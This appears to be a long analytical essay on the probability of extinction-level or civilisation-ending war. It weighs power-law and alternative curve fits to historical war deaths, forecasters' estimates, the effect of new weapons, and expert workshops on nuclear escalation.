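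For wars, they used 115 conflicts between 1816 and 1980 and measured each by its battle deaths relative to the population of the countries fighting. A power law fitted the upper part of the data acceptably. They then compared it with other curves by calculating how probable the observed wars would be under each. They ruled out an ordinary exponential curve, whose tail is thin. They could not rule out a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, or a "stretched exponential", whose tail is heavier than an exponential's but lighter than a power law's. Both fitted slightly better than the power law, but chance alone would produce a margin that large nearly half the time. They also could not rule out a power law with a cut-off, which drops away steeply beyond some size.

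They found no reason to prefer the power law or to reject it. They add that curves which look identical within the range of the data can give enormously different answers far outside it. Suppose, for example, that the power law is right except for a cut-off, so that the chance of exceeding x deaths is the usual chance multiplied by e^(−x/c), and let c be 50 million. In a list of 95 wars, Clauset's power law predicts about 0.8 wars as large as the Second World War, and the version with the cut-off predicts about 0.6. The real list has one, which doesn't help us choose between them. But at 8 billion deaths the cut-off multiplies the power law's answer by less than 1 in 10^69, which makes extinction by war impossible for any practical purpose. The 50 million is an invented number, but nobody could show from the data that it was wrong.

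When the data don't show which curve fits better, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman advise asking what process might produce each one. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky, in *Power Laws, Scaling, and Fractals in the Most Lethal International and Civil Wars*, give two reasons why the largest wars should be rarer than the pattern of smaller wars suggests. The first is that as a war drags on, it draws in more of the population, who then press their leaders to end it. Their example is Germany between 1916 and 1918, which had strikes, sabotage, food shortages and a naval mutiny. The second is that the international system has only so many states, possible alliances and weapons, and a government can manage only so many fronts at once.

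Both reasons are plausible, though neither shows where the curve should bend. Popular pressure did not stop Germany in the Second World War, which fought on until its enemies had overrun it. The statistical evidence for a bend is also weaker than it looks. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky studied the deadliest tenth of wars since 1816 and found a tail exponent of 1.09 for the 11 civil wars but only 0.55 for the 13 international ones, a group that includes colonial wars. Clauset found almost the same exponent, 0.53, for more ordinary-sized wars between states. So the civil wars seem to produce most of the bend, which fits the finding by Clauset and colleagues that civil wars de-escalate once they are very large and wars between states do not. Most of the wars that could threaten civilisation are between states.

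### Grilo's 111 curves

Vasco Grilo thought Clare had relied too heavily on the power law, so he tried to find out what all the other curves would imply. He also replaced Clare's measure, total deaths per war, with the share of humanity killed each year, because a war lasting a century could kill 8 billion people while births kept humanity going. (The world's population grew by almost 5% between 1939 and 1945.) He counted a war as causing extinction only if the annual share reached 100%.

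He took the Correlates of War figures for soldiers killed in each year from 1816 to 2014 and kept the deadliest tenth of years. He used standard software to fit 111 types of curve to the logarithms of those figures. To include civilians, he assumed that one died for every soldier killed. For each curve, he calculated the chance that war would kill everyone in a year from the deadliest tenth, then divided it by ten to get the chance for any given year.

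| | Chance of extinction by war, per year |
|---|---|
| Best-fitting power law | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Best-fitting generalised Pareto curve | 0 |
| Median of the 100 best-fitting curves | About 6 in 100 trillion |
| Mean of the same 100 curves | About 1 in 760 |

Grilo's power law gives almost exactly the yearly risk implied by Clare's 1%, although Grilo used a different unit and a different part of the data. They therefore disagree almost entirely because they chose different curves. Grilo preferred the median, which is about two billion times lower than the power law's estimate.

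He had a theoretical reason to expect a low number. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution comes to resemble a generalised Pareto curve, a family that includes both power laws and curves with a fixed upper limit. The best-fitting curve had an upper limit below extinction, so it gave a risk of exactly zero. Clauset, who commented on a draft, pointed out that the theory holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and nobody knows whether two centuries of wars are enough for it to be a good approximation.

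The fits themselves are poor evidence, and Clauset told Grilo that such calculations "are fun, but they are not science". A tenth of 199 years is only about 20 data points, and the deadliest of those years killed 0.15% of humanity in battle, so the curves have to be extrapolated more than 300 times beyond the data to reach extinction. About 100 of the 111 curves explained at least 99.7% of the variation, yet the risks they implied ranged from zero to several per cent a year. At 3% a year, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 400 chance of surviving those 199 years, so a high score on this measure of fit can't show which curve is right. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman had warned about the measure, which stays high even for data that don't follow the curve at all.

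### Clare's replies and his concession

Clare agreed with Grilo that his own estimate was very likely too high, and that he should have allowed for the chance that another curve was correct, but he thought Grilo had gone much too far. He still gave the power law some weight because Braumoeller had at least offered a theory of why wars should follow one, and Clare knew of no comparable theory for the other curves.

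He also doubted that years were the right unit. Fitting a curve this way treats each year as a separate draw, but 1943 was deadly largely because 1942 had been. Grilo replied that the power law gave the same answer for years as for wars, so the unit could hardly matter much. That is reassuring about the power law, but the other 110 curves might still give different answers for years and for wars.

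Clare also questioned whether past wars could be used to estimate the risk at all. He thought the Second World War was so large because global transport and new weapons had changed what a war could do, and that what was possible had changed again since. Grilo answered that better weapons tend to come with better defences and stronger deterrence, and that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend over the past six centuries.

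Clare's main objection was that the number was too small. Six in 100 trillion per year means one extinction-level war about every 15 trillion years, roughly a thousand times the age of the universe. He could not believe the risk was that low given the war in Ukraine, the tension over Taiwan and the world's 12,000 nuclear warheads. Grilo said that he meant the figure as a starting point, to adjust for present-day weapons and politics, and that it could easily be wrong by many factors of ten. But a starting point this low would stay very low after almost any adjustment. Evidence that made an extinction-level war a million times more likely would raise the risk only to about 6 in 100 million a year.

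Later in the exchange, Grilo made his best argument against Clare's original figure. He calculated that a curve can give a yearly extinction risk as high as the power law's only if a war that kills a tenth of humanity within a year has about a 15% chance of going on to kill everyone, which he found far too high. Clare thought it high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and suggested that his own estimate might be ten times too large. That would put the chance of an extinction-level war before 2100 at about 0.1%.

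### Mean or median

Grilo's headline number also depends on a purely statistical choice, which is how to combine the different answers from his 100 curves into a single figure. The median, the answer in the middle, is 6 in 100 trillion. The mean is 0.13%, about 20 billion times higher.

The gap is this large because a few high estimates raise the mean a lot but barely change the median. When Grilo added the curves one at a time, starting with the best fit, the mean yearly risk across the first 33 was about 1 in 9 trillion. The 34th gave a risk of 0.02%, which alone raised the mean to about 6 in a million.

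Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that something close to the mean is correct here. The curves are rival theories, and at most one of them can be true. If we don't know which, the overall risk is the average of their answers, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true. Suppose two engineers think a bridge cannot fall and a third puts the chance at 10%. The median is zero, but someone who trusts all three equally would put the risk at about 3%.

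Grilo replied that using a mean disregards how low the low estimates are, since the mean hardly changes whether a cautious expert says one in a thousand or one in a million. He also pointed out that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast has been more accurate than the mean. That record is a sensible reason to use medians for elections or product launches, where many people are guessing at the same thing and an extreme answer is probably a mistake. It is less persuasive for events so rare that no track record could show whether their probability is one in a million or one in a trillion.

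Greenblatt seems right about the principle, but the mean of these curves is no more believable than the median. A yearly risk of 0.13% adds up to nearly 10% before 2100, ten times Clare's original estimate. Both the mean and the median treat 100 curves as equally likely because they come in the same software package and fit the same 20 points. If the package had contained more heavy-tailed curves, the median would have been higher too.

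Grilo's median requires far more confidence that the power law is wrong than the evidence about the tail justifies. Someone who gives the power law a 10% chance of holding all the way to extinction, and thinks every other curve gives a negligible risk, should put the chance of an extinction-level war before 2100 at about 0.1%. If they give it a 1% chance, the figure is about 0.01%. To get down to Grilo's median, they would have to give it a chance of about one in two billion. The evidence does justify cutting the power law's own estimate by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

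### Why killing everyone is hard

There are also reasons to doubt an extinction-level war that don't depend on curve-fitting. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected to Clare's estimate, arguing that a war would be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90% of the population. By then neither side would have much left to win, or many people left to fight with. Clare came to agree, and in his profile for 80,000 Hours he calls a 1.5% chance of an extinction-level war in a century too high, because the logistics of killing everyone would be enormously complex and leaders would have strong reasons to stop first.

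Some of the worst war losses on record still left most of the population alive. Athens lost between a quarter and a third of its people in the Peloponnesian War, according to Gat, and Germany lost between a fifth and a third in the Thirty Years' War. Gat also notes that most of the civilians Germany killed in the Second World War died from deliberate starvation, exposure or mass execution, not from advanced weapons. Killing people in these ways requires an army that controls the territory and an organisation that keeps working, so a collapsing state could hardly do it on every island and in every mountain valley on Earth.

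This is a strong argument against extinction but a much weaker one against the end of civilisation. If a war killed the same share of the world's population as the Thirty Years' War killed of Germany's, between 1.6 and 2.7 billion people would die. 80,000 Hours makes a related argument from the Paraguayan War. Unless wars between large countries are less intense than wars between small ones, we should expect some war to combine Paraguay's rate of loss with the number of people involved in the Second World War.

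The argument also assumes that the killing stops when the fighting does. That was mostly true of rifles and artillery, but a famine or an engineered disease could keep killing people after the war ended.

### Samotsvety's forecasts

Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, went through Clare's estimates and gave their own:

| This century | Clare | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|
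| A great-power war | 45% | 23.5% |
| A war at least as bad as the Second World War | About 10% | 25% |
| An extinction-level war | About 1% | 0.1% |

Samotsvety's forecasters put the chance of a war as bad as the Second World War at 25%, slightly above their 23.5% for any great-power war. They explained that they weren't sure whether the first question covered only wars between great powers. The 25% must include other wars, such as a huge civil war or a nuclear war between two smaller powers, because otherwise it could not exceed 23.5%.

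The 25% estimate is still hard to reconcile with the historical record. Most great-power wars killed far fewer people than the Second World War. Even if half of future ones were as deadly, they would account for only about 12 of the 25 percentage points. Wars without two great powers on opposite sides would have to account for the other 13, and no war of that kind since 1816 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The unclear question probably explains part of the estimate, and it would be a mistake to read the 25% as a considered view that such a war is more than twice as likely as Clare thought.

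A war that reaches the scale of the Second World War has about a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone on Clare's figures, and a 1 in 250 chance on Samotsvety's. Samotsvety's forecasters doubted that Braumoeller's model would hold at the extreme, and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone in a war. Some were unsure whether to count a war that left humanity so weak that another disaster killed the survivors.

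Five people who had already read Clare's figures are a small sample, and a combined forecast can hide deep disagreement. When seven forecasters contributed to a Samotsvety estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in a given month, their answers ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. Still, Clare's possible tenfold correction would also bring his estimate to 0.1%, which is the bottom of the range he gave in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. Nobody in this exchange estimated the chance of a war that ends civilisation but leaves survivors. On Samotsvety's figures, it could be anywhere from a fraction of a per cent to more than 20%.

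## The case that new weapons make past wars a poor guide

Clare and Grilo fitted very different curves, but both fitted them to wars that began after 1815. On the third view, wars fought with cannon and horses are a poor guide to wars fought with missiles, pathogens or autonomous weapons, because states can now kill far more people in far less time. Clare accepts much of this argument. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, he writes that data going back to 1816 probably understate the chance of a huge war this century, even though he thinks the power law overstates it.

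### The growth of war-making capacity

The historian Ian Morris uses the term "war-making capacity" for the number of fighters that states can field, adjusted for the power and range of their weapons, their speed of deployment, their defences and their logistics. He guesses that it grew about fiftyfold in the West during the twentieth century. Clare treats the idea as an aid to intuition, since nobody could calculate it exactly.

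Technology and wealth have both increased the damage a war could do. The world economy is more than ten times larger than it was at the end of the Second World War, so states can afford bigger arsenals. They own roughly 10,000 nuclear warheads, and a typical one is 15 to 20 times as powerful as the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Clare thinks a modern war could kill a tenth of humanity in hours, a share that Genghis Khan took two decades to kill.

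Nuclear weapons can also make a war escalate faster. In the past, a government that wanted to escalate had to conscript more soldiers and turn more factories over to weapons. Clauset and colleagues expect large escalations to be occasional because each one takes new capacity or resources that civilians need. Nuclear powers already have that capacity before a war begins, so a pattern of escalation measured from year to year may not show how a missile war would grow. If such a war lasted only an afternoon, diplomats would have almost no time to stop it.

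New weapons also weaken the sceptics' argument that the curve of war sizes bends downwards. If past wars stopped growing partly because armies lacked the means to kill more people, deadlier weapons would move the bend towards larger wars. The invented cut-off at 50 million deaths multiplied the power law's chance of 8 billion deaths by less than 1 in 10^69. If weapons ten times deadlier moved the cut-off to 500 million, the multiplier would be about 1 in 9 million, which is still tiny but more than 10^60 times larger. If the bend came from popular pressure to end the fighting, new weapons might not move it at all.

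### Deaths since 1400

The longest record shows no clear rise in the share of humanity that died in war as muskets gave way to machine guns and bombers. If deadlier weapons led to deadlier wars, that share should have risen.

The political scientist Peter Brecke compiled that record, trying to list every political conflict since 1400 that killed at least 32 people in a year. Unlike the Correlates of War, it includes civilians as well as combatants, and it covers three times as many years, which *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* lists among its advantages. Grilo (2024), in *Variance of the annual conflict and epidemic/pandemic deaths*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the share of humanity killed each year. The line falls by about a quarter per century. But time accounts for only 8% of the variation, and Grilo isn't sure the line would still fall after a better adjustment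 for missing deaths.

The death rate could trend downward while the danger grew, if the worst years got worse as ordinary years improved. Grilo therefore also measured how widely the logarithm of the death rate varied within each ten-year period. The variation grew slightly over the centuries, but time explained less than 2% of the changes in it.

The record has large gaps. Our World in Data warns that its *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), the version Grilo used, is least complete for the distant past and for places outside Europe. Brecke thought the material he had not yet entered could add 20% or more to the catalogue. Where he found no death toll for a conflict, Our World in Data enters the minimum of 32 deaths. These gaps probably make the early centuries look too peaceful. If so, the true death rate fell faster than Grilo's line.

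Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi (2018) drew a less hopeful conclusion from the same catalogue in *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years*. They found that the number of wars had grown more slowly than the population, and concluded that wars have become "less frequent but more destructive". Wars seem to have become more destructive only in the number of people killed. If the yearly share of humanity killed stayed roughly level while the number of wars rose, the average war must have killed a smaller share.

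A shorter record supports the same conclusion. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) took 570 wars between 1816 and 2007 and compared the proportion above various sizes before and after each possible turning point. He found no convincing evidence of a decline when he measured size by raw battle deaths. When he divided deaths by world population, the probability of a decline passed 66%, his threshold for calling it likely, and was highest for a change in 1947. This is modest evidence, especially because the date was picked after looking at the data. But he found no sign on either measure that wars had become more severe, even though weapons improved and the population grew several times over.

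Van Weezel also points out that technology can make armies larger or smaller. Railways helped states to mobilise much larger armies from about 1859, while guided missiles coincided with smaller armies from about 1970.

### How armies adapted

The military historian Trevor Dupuy found a similar pattern in battles. Weapons have become more lethal since antiquity, and the increase has been much faster since the middle of the nineteenth century. Yet The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) reports that the share of soldiers killed or wounded per day of battle has mostly fallen since 1600, with some exceptions in the nineteenth century.

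Dupuy's main explanation was that armies spread out soldiers who had once stood in dense lines, so each shell hit fewer of them. According to The Dupuy Institute, losses of troops and tanks in the Arab-Israeli War of 1973 were similar to those in intense battles of the Second World War, and casualty rates in both wars were lower than in the First World War. Armies have also been slow to learn how to use new weapons. Dupuy could name only six tactical systems, from Alexander the Great's to the German blitzkrieg, that matched weapons and tactics well enough to win decisively with few losses.

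But a lower daily casualty rate doesn't make a war smaller if armies fight for months instead of a day. Cities also can't spread out the way soldiers can. Dupuy made an exception for strategic nuclear weapons, the only weapons he thought had changed warfare before anyone worked out tactics for them. He added that their full effect had "yet to be tested in war".

His evidence and Brecke's give good reason to doubt that every advance in weapons makes wars deadlier, but they are a much weaker guide to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Apart from the two bombs dropped on Japan, the wars on record since 1400 were fought without nuclear weapons, so we can't infer what a large nuclear exchange would do from the lack of a clear trend over those six centuries.

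### Danger without a war

New weapons can also cause a disaster before anyone fights. Clare calls tension between great powers a risk factor, which means it makes other dangers worse even if it never causes a catastrophe itself. He imagines a "tension metre" that would have read low after the Soviet Union collapsed and high for most of the Cold War. The superpowers never fought each other directly, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986.

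Clare's clearest example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing the weapons for decades, because its leaders wanted a military advantage. It never used them in combat, but accidental releases from its research facilities killed dozens of people and, in Clare's view, could have started a pandemic. Deaths from such accidents don't appear in any list of wars, so no curve fitted to past wars can include the risk of a much larger accident.

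Tension also makes ordinary mistakes more dangerous. On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot turned back in time, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation. At a less tense time, he might have assumed it was a navigation error, as it was.

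States that fear each other may also rush a new technology into use and neglect safety, a worry that now extends to AI. They find it harder to cooperate, too. In 2022 China left climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan, and Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

Tension could also reduce some of the danger, because states that expect an attack spend more on defences, and some defences would help against accidents too. Clare has said he is very uncertain about the net effect. The Soviet programme shows that tension can create a danger without a war, but one example can't show how large that danger usually is.

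In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that great-power war effectively contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, which is more than all natural hazards combined, including asteroids and volcanoes. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's long-term prospects.

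### Clare's estimate, weapon by weapon

Clare estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. The two ends of this range come from different methods.

For the low end he considered each type of weapon separately:

1. 80,000 Hours had estimated a 0.01% chance that nuclear weapons directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Clare attributed about half of that, 0.005%, to a major conflict that escalates.
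2. He guessed that biological weapons pose a similar risk, or possibly a higher one.
3. He then assumed 0.005% each for AI, for weapons that nobody can yet foresee, and for conventional war.
4. Treating the five as roughly mutually exclusive, he added them to get 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

Clare based the upper limit of his estimate on past wars. Braumoeller's odds imply a risk of 1.5% per century, which Clare thought too high, so he settled on 1%.

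Clare then doubled both figures, because he guessed that the risk of a war doing permanent harm without causing extinction was about as large as the risk of extinction. For example, a totalitarian state could win and use digital surveillance to stay in power indefinitely.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level war | 0.025% | 1% |
| Permanent harm without extinction | 0.025% | 1% |
| Total | 0.05% | 2% |

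The low end of Clare's estimate looks more precise than it is. Only the nuclear figure rests on a separate estimate, and he reused it for the other four entries. If AI or an unforeseen weapon were 20 times more dangerous than he assumed, that entry would rise to 0.1% and the extinction total to 0.12%, almost five times his figure. Using a different model earlier, he had put the risk from great-power conflict before 2100 at 1% to 2% and attributed more than 99% of it to future weapons. In the newer estimate, unforeseen weapons and AI together account for two-fifths of the low end.

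Clare's range also excludes accidents like the Soviet leaks, because he counts only catastrophes that a war causes directly. It leaves out any collapse from which people eventually recover, and he thinks they probably would recover if civilisation fell. The chance of a civilisation-ending war could therefore be well above 2% even if his range is right.

### Two ways a new weapon could add to the risk

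A simple model can combine the risk from a new weapon with the background risk. All the inputs below are illustrative, and the results are useful for comparing weapons, not as forecasts.

Suppose 15 wars start in the next 30 years and each has Braumoeller's 3 in 10,000 chance, or about 1 in 3,300, of killing everyone. The risk without any new weapon is:

1 − (1 − 1/3,300)^15 ≈ 0.45%

This starting point is probably much too high, for the reasons that Clare and Grilo debated, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

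The first kind of weapon adds a risk that does not depend on war. An engineered pathogen, for example, might escape from a laboratory. If the chance that such an escape kills everyone within 30 years is 0.1%, the total rises to about 0.55%.

The second kind makes every war deadlier. If a new weapon multiplies the deaths in each war by ten, a war that would have killed 800 million people now kills 8 billion. The chance of reaching 8 billion becomes what the chance of reaching 800 million used to be. On a power law with tail exponent a, making wars k times deadlier therefore multiplies the chance of passing any fixed threshold by k^a. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times deadlier means:

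10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times more likely

Each war's chance of killing everyone rises from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 1,040. If the weapon also makes states more willing to fight, so that wars become 20% more common, the total risk reaches 1.7%.

| Illustrative case | Wars in 30 years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No new weapon | 15 | 0.45% |
| Separate hazard of 0.1% | 15 | 0.55% |
| Every war ten times deadlier | 15 | 1.4% |
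| Ten times deadlier and 20% more wars | 18 | 1.7% |

The 20% is the most debatable of these inputs because even its sign is uncertain. Many scholars expect more wars when weapons favour the attacker. But *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that the historical record suggests wars were less frequent when attackers had a greater advantage, and cites the unusually peaceful nineteenth century.

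Which kind of weapon matters more depends on the background risk. If the power law overstates that risk a hundredfold, the starting figure is 0.0045%. Making every war ten times deadlier would raise it only to 0.014%, but the separate hazard would still add its full 0.1%, bringing the total to 23 times the starting figure. So someone can think that ordinary wars almost never threaten humanity and still worry a great deal about a laboratory leak. Preventing wars would do little about that hazard unless it also reduced the tension that leads states to build such laboratories.

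### How many wars a weapon must deter

A deadlier weapon can also make states more careful, as nuclear weapons may have done. If it deters a fraction d of wars, the number of wars falls to (1 − d) of what it was, while the risk per war rises by k^a. The two effects cancel when:

(1 − d) × k^a = 1, so d = 1 − 1/k^a

If a weapon makes wars ten times deadlier and the exponent is 0.5, d is 1 − 1/3.2, or about 68%. The weapon must deter about two-thirds of wars, cutting them from 15 to fewer than five in 30 years, just to keep the risk from rising. The 80% cut that Clare assumed for a durable peace would be enough for this weapon, but not for one that makes wars a hundred times deadlier, which would have to deter 90% of them.

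Whether deterrence offsets the added deadliness of nuclear weapons depends on whether the aim is to reduce expected deaths or the chance of a war passing a fixed death toll. In a footnote to his profile, Clare supposes that nuclear weapons make wars x times deadlier and deterrence makes them y times rarer. Expected harm then falls only if y is larger than x, and he finds it plausible that both are around ten. If so, expected deaths stay about the same, but the chance of a war passing the fixed toll falls by about two-thirds, because wars are ten times rarer and, on this curve, a tenfold rise in deadliness only triples each war's chance of passing it.

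The result is also sensitive to the tail exponent. Martelloni and colleagues found exponents of about 0.87 to 0.89 after adjusting deaths for population. With 0.88, wars ten times deadlier would pass a threshold about 7.6 times as often:

| Wars become | Share to deter, exponent 0.5 | Share to deter, exponent 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times deadlier | 29% | 46% |
| 10 times deadlier | 68% | 87% |
| 100 times deadlier | 90% | 98% |

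A higher exponent makes giant wars rarer, which lowers the background risk but makes that risk more sensitive to new weapons. The exponent of 0.88 is less certain than Clauset's 0.53 because Martelloni and colleagues judged their curves by a measure of fit that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman had warned against. They also got exponents of about 1.1 for the largest conflicts before adjusting for population.

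### Where the model fails

The model treats all wars alike, but only some states would own the new weapon. If three of the 15 wars involved its owners, making those three ten times deadlier would raise the total risk to 0.65%, compared with 1.4% if all 15 became ten times deadlier. The rise would be larger if those three were also the most likely to escalate, as wars between great powers probably are. To offset the rise, deterrence would have to prevent two-thirds of the wars between owners, and preventing border clashes between other states would hardly help.

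It also assumes that a weapon multiplies deaths by the same factor in every war. That can't hold for the deadliest wars, where too few people are left to kill. A missile that kills ten times as many people in a city still doesn't reach people on a remote island. The power law gives the same 3.2 for any threshold, but that figure is easier to believe for a war that ends civilisation than for one that kills everyone.

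A weapon might change the shape of the curve as well as its scale. If automated systems made small wars more likely to run out of control, for example, the tail exponent could fall. On a curve that starts at 7,061 battle deaths, as Clauset's does, lowering the exponent from 0.5 to 0.4 would make a war with 8 billion deaths about four times more likely. That is a larger increase than would come from making every war ten times deadlier.

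A weapon's deadliness also affects deterrence. Leaders who know what a weapon can do may be less likely to start a war, and may stop one sooner, before it escalates. But they may also attack early to destroy an enemy's weapon before the enemy can use it.

Nuclear weapons are especially hard to fit into the model because they already affect part of the data. The record since 1945 includes any deterrent effect they have had, but not what they would do in a large war, because nobody has used one in combat since Nagasaki.

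## Whether a clash between nuclear powers stays limited

A fight between two nuclear powers threatens civilisation only if one side uses a nuclear weapon and both then keep escalating until they are destroying each other's cities. People who think the risk is small usually expect leaders to stop before one of those steps. History can't settle whether they would, because the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons had none itself. The evidence comes from near misses and specialists' forecasts.

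### What the near misses prove

The U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace on 27 October 1962 turned back before anyone fired, but India and Pakistan have fought each other. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India spent about two months driving them out. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people, but India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan itself. Pakistan fired back, and within four days each was attacking the other's air bases. They then agreed to a ceasefire.

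These episodes show that nuclear-armed states can fight and stop, but not that they usually will. Even if each of the three had carried a 50% chance of going nuclear, there would have been a 12.5% chance (0.5^3) that none did, so that outcome would have been unlikely but plausible.

Researchers at the London think tank Chatham House have compiled a longer list, of 12 occasions when the world came close to nuclear use. If each had carried a 25% risk, the chance of getting through all 12 would be about 3%, so an average risk that high is hard to believe. The chance would be 28% if each had carried a 10% risk, and 89% at 1% each. Getting through all 12 would not be surprising in either case, so we can't tell from the list whether the typical risk was 10% or 1%.

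Counting years gives much the same result. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. The chance of that is about 4% if the yearly risk is 4%, 44% if it is 1% and 92% if it is 0.1%. The record is therefore decent evidence against a yearly risk of several per cent, but it barely helps in choosing between lower figures.

The limits that India and Pakistan observed also loosened between 1999 and 2025. Leaders who have survived one clash may conclude that they can safely go further in the next. If so, judging by past restraint would lead us to underestimate the risk of escalation.

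### A ladder that starts with 25 deaths

Governments use estimates of nuclear risk even though they can't derive them from the historical record. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew that November, so nobody learned whether the estimate was right. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even a rise from 5% to 15% would have been extremely serious, and that such fears partly explained American reluctance to give Ukraine long-range weapons.

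Both examples appear in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which studies how far specialists agree on numbers like these. It is based on three one-day workshops held in 2024 on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear policy experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. They gave 39 sets of answers, because one person attended two workshops and another attended all three.

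Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. In one, the United States announces that it will station nuclear warheads in South Korea again. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise, and an allied strike on the missile battery kills 12 North Korean soldiers. North Korea then fires ten missiles at an air base, killing eight South Koreans and five Americans.

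The participants estimated how likely each crisis was to climb a ladder:

| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The crisis has killed 25 people |
| 1 | Another 100 people have died |
| 2 | The adversary has put its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States has used a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon against a US state |

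Each estimate was a conditional probability, the chance of reaching one threshold given that the crisis had already reached another. Participants had to estimate the five steps from each threshold to the next. They could also add shortcuts, such as a jump from the initial crisis straight to a nuclear alert. Without shortcuts, the chance of reaching the top is the five steps multiplied together. If every step has a 10% chance:

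0.1^5 = 1 in 100,000

If every step has a 1% chance:

0.01^5 = 1 in 10 billion

A tenfold disagreement about each step therefore becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers don't think such gaps are just noise, because earlier research found that skilled geopolitical forecasters can usually tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance. They are less sure that nuclear specialists can make that distinction.

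The actual disagreements were far larger. For one crisis involving China, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance that it would escalate to a nuclear attack on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the highest estimate implied an average wait of 11 seconds before such an attack, and the lowest implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

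In probabilities, that is about 9% against about 1 in 10^21. Split equally across five steps, the first participant's forecast gives each step about a 62% chance and the second's about 1 in 15,000. The second figure is hard to defend for any of the steps, since nobody has observed anything like 15,000 crises between nuclear powers. Participants who gave the lowest forecasts may just have meant "practically never". The high end deserves more attention, because 9% is not absurd and would be alarming if right.

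The answers varied too widely to show whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were more dangerous, or whether it mattered how a crisis began. The researchers now regret giving each workshop a different adversary. If all three groups had considered the same four crises, their answers would have been directly comparable.

### How a crisis would climb

Participants said in discussion that nobody could know how a crisis would unfold, but they gave estimates that implied much more confidence. A crisis could lead to an attack on a US state by 16 possible routes. Judging by their estimates, participants gave the route they thought most likely an average 70–75% chance of being the one taken if such an attack happened, compared with about 6% if all 16 were equally likely.

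But they disagreed on the route. Between them, they favoured five to eight different routes in each crisis. In one involving North Korea, a participant was 99.999% sure that an attack on a US state would come straight from the initial crisis, while another was certain that it would come only after every other threshold had been crossed. The exercise's design could explain part of this confidence, since anyone who added no shortcuts was automatically counted as certain of the step-by-step route.

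Participants also disagreed about whether the original quarrel would still matter after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Some thought leaders would keep weighing what they stood to gain, so a war over Taiwan would develop differently from an accidental clash. Others thought national survival would outweigh every other concern. In 18 of the 39 sets of answers, escalation after first use followed the same pattern in all four crises.

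The answers showed no link between people's expertise and how likely they thought escalation was. But with only 39 sets of answers, spread over many orders of magnitude, even a fivefold difference between specialists and forecasters could easily have gone unnoticed.

The Carnegie Endowment also calculated which steps would be most useful to make less likely. If every crisis climbed one step at a time, cutting any step's probability by 1% would cut the chance of reaching the top by 1%, so all five would be equally good targets. If crises can skip steps, the upper steps matter more, probably because more routes pass through them. But participants who were told which step mattered most in their own forecasts often struggled to think of a practical way to prevent it.

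Nuclear alerts looked like a more promising target. Participants' numbers implied that if an adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40–45% chance it would do so before the crisis had killed another 100 people. Governments have alerted their nuclear forces in several past crises, so there is some experience to learn from.

### Control after first use

About two-thirds of the answers were optimistic about keeping a nuclear war limited, but the definition of optimism was fairly loose. An answer counted as optimistic if it rated a nuclear war most likely to end with the adversary's use of nuclear weapons in the region, less likely to end with American use, and least likely to end with an attack on a US state. An optimist could therefore put the chance of an attack on a US state at anything below one in three. For example, chances of 36%, 33% and 31% for the three endings would qualify.

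"Nuclear use" was also defined broadly, as any detonation outside a state's own territory, including a test over the open sea that hurt nobody. Participants thought that a test or demonstration was the most likely form of nuclear use by an adversary, and that the United States probably wouldn't respond to one with a nuclear weapon. Their optimism is therefore partly about a war in which the first nuclear explosion kills no one, and is much weaker evidence of what would follow a strike on an air base or a city.

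Of the remaining answers, 19% implied that the adversary would be more willing than the United States to take nuclear risks, and 10% implied the reverse. The China workshop had the smallest share of optimists, although its participants generally described China as cautious. They also expected China to have the stronger conventional forces in the region by 2029, which might make the United States more willing to use nuclear weapons.

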